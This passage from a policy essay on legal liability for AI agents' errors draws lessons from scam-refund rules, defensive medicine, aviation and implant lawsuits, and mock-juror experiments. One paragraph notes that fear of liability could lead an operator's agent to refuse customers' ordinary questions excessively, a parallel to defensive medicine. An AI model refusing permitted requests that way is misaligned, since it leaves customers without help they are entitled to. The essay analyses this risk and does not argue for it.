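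Publicity had much less effect. Since October 2023 the PSR had published fraud figures for the 14 largest banking groups, but few firms gave this as a reason to invest. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the banks that did badly. This is evidence against relying on reputation instead of liability, because these customers could look up how well their banks performed.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on what one counts.

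| Estimated effect | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, which the rule does not cover | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both additions** | **−4 to +8** |

The last calculation attributes the whole rise in international scams to the rule, which is probably too harsh. The evaluators also think that scams would have grown without the rule, in which case it prevented more than £73 million in losses. That is plausible, but they could not measure it. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so little can be learned about that kind of fraud from the first year's data.

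A further worry was that customers would become careless once they expected a refund. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and PSR (2026) reports no sign of a decline in caution through March 2026. The rejection rate may understate carelessness, because firms told the evaluators that they found it hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so carelessness may increase as more people learn about it.

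Half of the victims also never sought a refund, although they could have done so without going to court. According to the PSR, firms refunded 88% of qualifying losses in the rule's first 18 months. As a share of all scam losses, including those the rule excludes, refunds rose from 54% to 65%.

Of these cases, this one is probably the closest to the everyday errors of AI agents, because it involves many modest losses at businesses that already use software to screen transactions. One important difference is that criminals respond to prevention by going elsewhere. If a travel agency installs an automated check that stops wrong answers about fares, those errors don't start happening somewhere else, though a thief who manipulates agents might look for an operator without a check.

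The rule also left out some companies that could have helped prevent scams. About 30% of losses come from scams that start on online platforms, but the platforms pay none of the refunds. A law that made only operators pay for agents' errors would similarly leave out developers.

### Patients who could not sue

Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests and treatments that do patients little good, known as defensive medicine. This practice is hard to measure because nearly every American patient can sue. In the US Military Health System, however, active-duty service members cannot sue over care they receive from military doctors on a base. Retirees and relatives of service members can sue, and so can active-duty patients who go to civilian hospitals under contract with the military.

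The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences to isolate the effect of lawsuits. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that their data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Because on-base and off-base hospitals differ in other ways, the researchers took the difference between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients and subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places, such as retirees. For instance, if care on base cost 8% less for active-duty patients and 3% less for retirees, the researchers would attribute the remaining five percentage points to the right to sue.

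Frakes and Gruber (2019) also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. With either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Their death and readmission rates were no worse, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive and called their evidence on both spending and outcomes "suggestive."

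Malpractice law is a negligence rule, which in theory leads people to take the right amount of care. These doctors seem to have taken more care than that when patients could sue. One likely reason is that a doctor who isn't sure what a court will require has more to fear from skipping a test than from ordering an unnecessary one, especially if somebody else pays for it.

A travel agency pays for its own checks, so it has less reason than a doctor does to order useless ones. But refusing to answer questions mostly hurts its customers, so excessive refusal by its agent is the closer parallel to defensive medicine. An operator might also pass more questions to clerks than it needs to, since a court can easily see that a clerk handled them.

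The effect may differ in size outside the military. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers describe the impact on total American spending as limited. Doctors who treated both patients who could sue and patients who couldn't may have kept the same habits with both, so a general ban on lawsuits might have had a larger effect.

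Operators might be less careful without liability, even if doctors would not be. Doctors have years of training and meet the people they might harm, while the travel agency may never hear from a customer whose ticket turned out to be nonrefundable.

### Pilots who lost the right to sue

Until 1994, the maker of a small plane could face a lawsuit over an aircraft it had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended that liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Owners of about 65% of small aircraft immediately lost the right to sue the manufacturer. By 1997, Cessna's general counsel estimated that the number of new lawsuits against the company each year had fallen by more than half.

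Most changes in product liability affect makers and users at the same time, so it is hard to tell who caused a change in accidents. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, avoided this problem because a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane when it turns 18. A sudden drop in accidents at that age probably comes from something the owner or pilot does.

The end of the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post in which Tabarrok summarizes the published study. Owners flew the exempt planes less often, and less often at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. These changes are consistent with Shavell's model, which predicts that victims who have to bear their own losses will take more care and engage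 less in the risky activity.

Pilots responded to the prospect of compensation even though a careless pilot can die, so an operator that risks only money may respond more strongly. The pilot corresponds to the operator and the aircraft maker to the developer, so the result supports limiting a developer's indemnity to part of each loss.

The study doesn't test whether the old liability had made planes safer in the first place, because the manufacturer's design was fixed before the owner lost the right to sue. Eighteen years is also a very long time in AI, so a rule that freed developers from liability for a model after that period would protect them only when almost nobody was still using it.

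### Products that companies stopped making

Annual sales of small American aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits and their costs rose. A fall that large can have many causes, but Helland and Tabarrok report that Cessna and Beech left the market because of liability and returned soon after Congress passed the law. Piper also returned, after a bankruptcy. Industry production then rose substantially.

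Pilots had fewer new planes to choose from, but small planes already existed, so medical implants provide better evidence on innovation. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt around 1990. Injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Silicone suppliers faced lawsuits over breast implants at about the same time. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

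Galasso and Luo studied how lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials affected innovation by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical technologies. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, but the suppliers' own patenting on these materials did not fall noticeably. The lawsuits mainly reduced innovation by the suppliers' customers, the implant makers. In 1998 Congress gave these suppliers broad protection from such lawsuits.

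The patent count shows how liability can spread through a supply chain. Implants were a tiny market for a chemical company, so the easiest way to avoid the risk was to leave that market. The count doesn't show how many of the lost inventions would have helped patients, and some might have been dangerous.

A developer could do the same with risky customers. Suppose the travel agency pays it $10,000 a year, and it faces a 1% yearly chance of paying $1 million for a data leak there. Its expected liability equals its revenue from the agency. The developer could raise its price, but if it can't tell which agencies are careful, it may refuse all of them. That risk is a serious objection to making every company in the chain jointly liable, particularly if the law also stops a developer from passing the cost on by contract. But developers depend on business customers much more than DuPont depended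 on implant makers, so they are more likely to drop particular uses than to leave the market.

### How jurors divide the blame

How much an operator expects to pay also depends on how jurors apply the law. In the November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors who first blamed the AI system often shifted that blame to the victim or the user. Each participant judged two of four written cases, which included a leaked manuscript and a harmful weight-loss plan.

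One participant first put 15% of the fault on the AI system, 40% on the company behind it, 35% on the user and 10% on the victim. When the AI system was no longer an option, the participant put 30% on the company, 45% on the user and 25% on the victim. If each party paid only for its own share of a $1 million loss, the company would pay $250,000 less under the second split than if it had taken over the AI system's 15%, and the victim would bear $150,000 more.

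Most participants who moved blame did so less dramatically. Of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI system, at least part of its share went to the user but not the victim in 31, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17. Some of this was expected, because removing the AI system would increase everyone else's share proportionally. After the researchers adjusted for that, only 26 of 95 usable allocations still showed a shift towards the user, the victim or both.

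This tendency could reduce what a travel agency owes when its customers use its agent, but increase what a user like Alice owes. People's general views about whether AI systems can plan or feel had little connection with how much they blamed those systems.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes how much the company pays. Contributory negligence takes effect when the victim is even 1% at fault, and joint and several liability does so when the company is. Milder versions of these rules start at 50% for the victim and 51% for the company.

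About two thirds of the participants learned one of these rules, and a calculator showed them what each party would pay as they typed in percentages. They rarely tried to get around the rule: 10 of their 258 allocations crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only rules without thresholds. After statistical adjustment, the threshold rules together made a result on the victim's side 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6 points, but no single rule had a clear effect.

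The few who did cross a threshold did not mention money in their explanations. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just low enough for the victim to recover something, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming it had promised to keep data safe, though the written case did not say so.

The researchers conclude that states could make careless AI companies and users jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to find someone who can pay. The same result implies that if a state denied compensation to every careless customer, jurors who considered a traveller 10% at fault for not reading the fare conditions would probably say so, even though she would then get nothing. Real juries may be more flexible. An earlier study the researchers cite found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% fault in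 states where that finding ended her claim, but it could not show that the rule caused the difference.

Experiments on whether people blame machines more than humans have had mixed results. In one that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more. In a third, people wanted both developers and users to pay for harm caused by machines, but expected more from developers.

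In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation. When the system had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor more favorably for accepting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

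A clerk who reviews an agent's work could face the same kind of judgment. If overriding an ordinary recommendation looks bad in court, the clerk has a reason to approve it even when she has doubts, and human review will catch fewer errors. But doctors and travel clerks are very different, and people's views of medical AI may have changed since 2021.

### What AI operators themselves have done

None of these studies measured what operators of AI agents spend on checks, or how that spending changed with liability. The Aesthetify case is a single example, in which the German clinic quickly corrected its chatbot after a consumer association complained. But the fix was cheap, and nobody knows what the clinic would have done if one of its own patients had complained instead.

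New laws may soon allow better comparisons. Colorado's rules on dividing fault between developers and operators apply to decisions from January 2027, so researchers could compare how employers test hiring software there and in neighboring states. They would have to measure errors as well as spending, because the American banks Anderson studied spent less than the British ones but had less fraud. National employers would complicate the comparison, since many use the same software in every state and might improve it everywhere at once.
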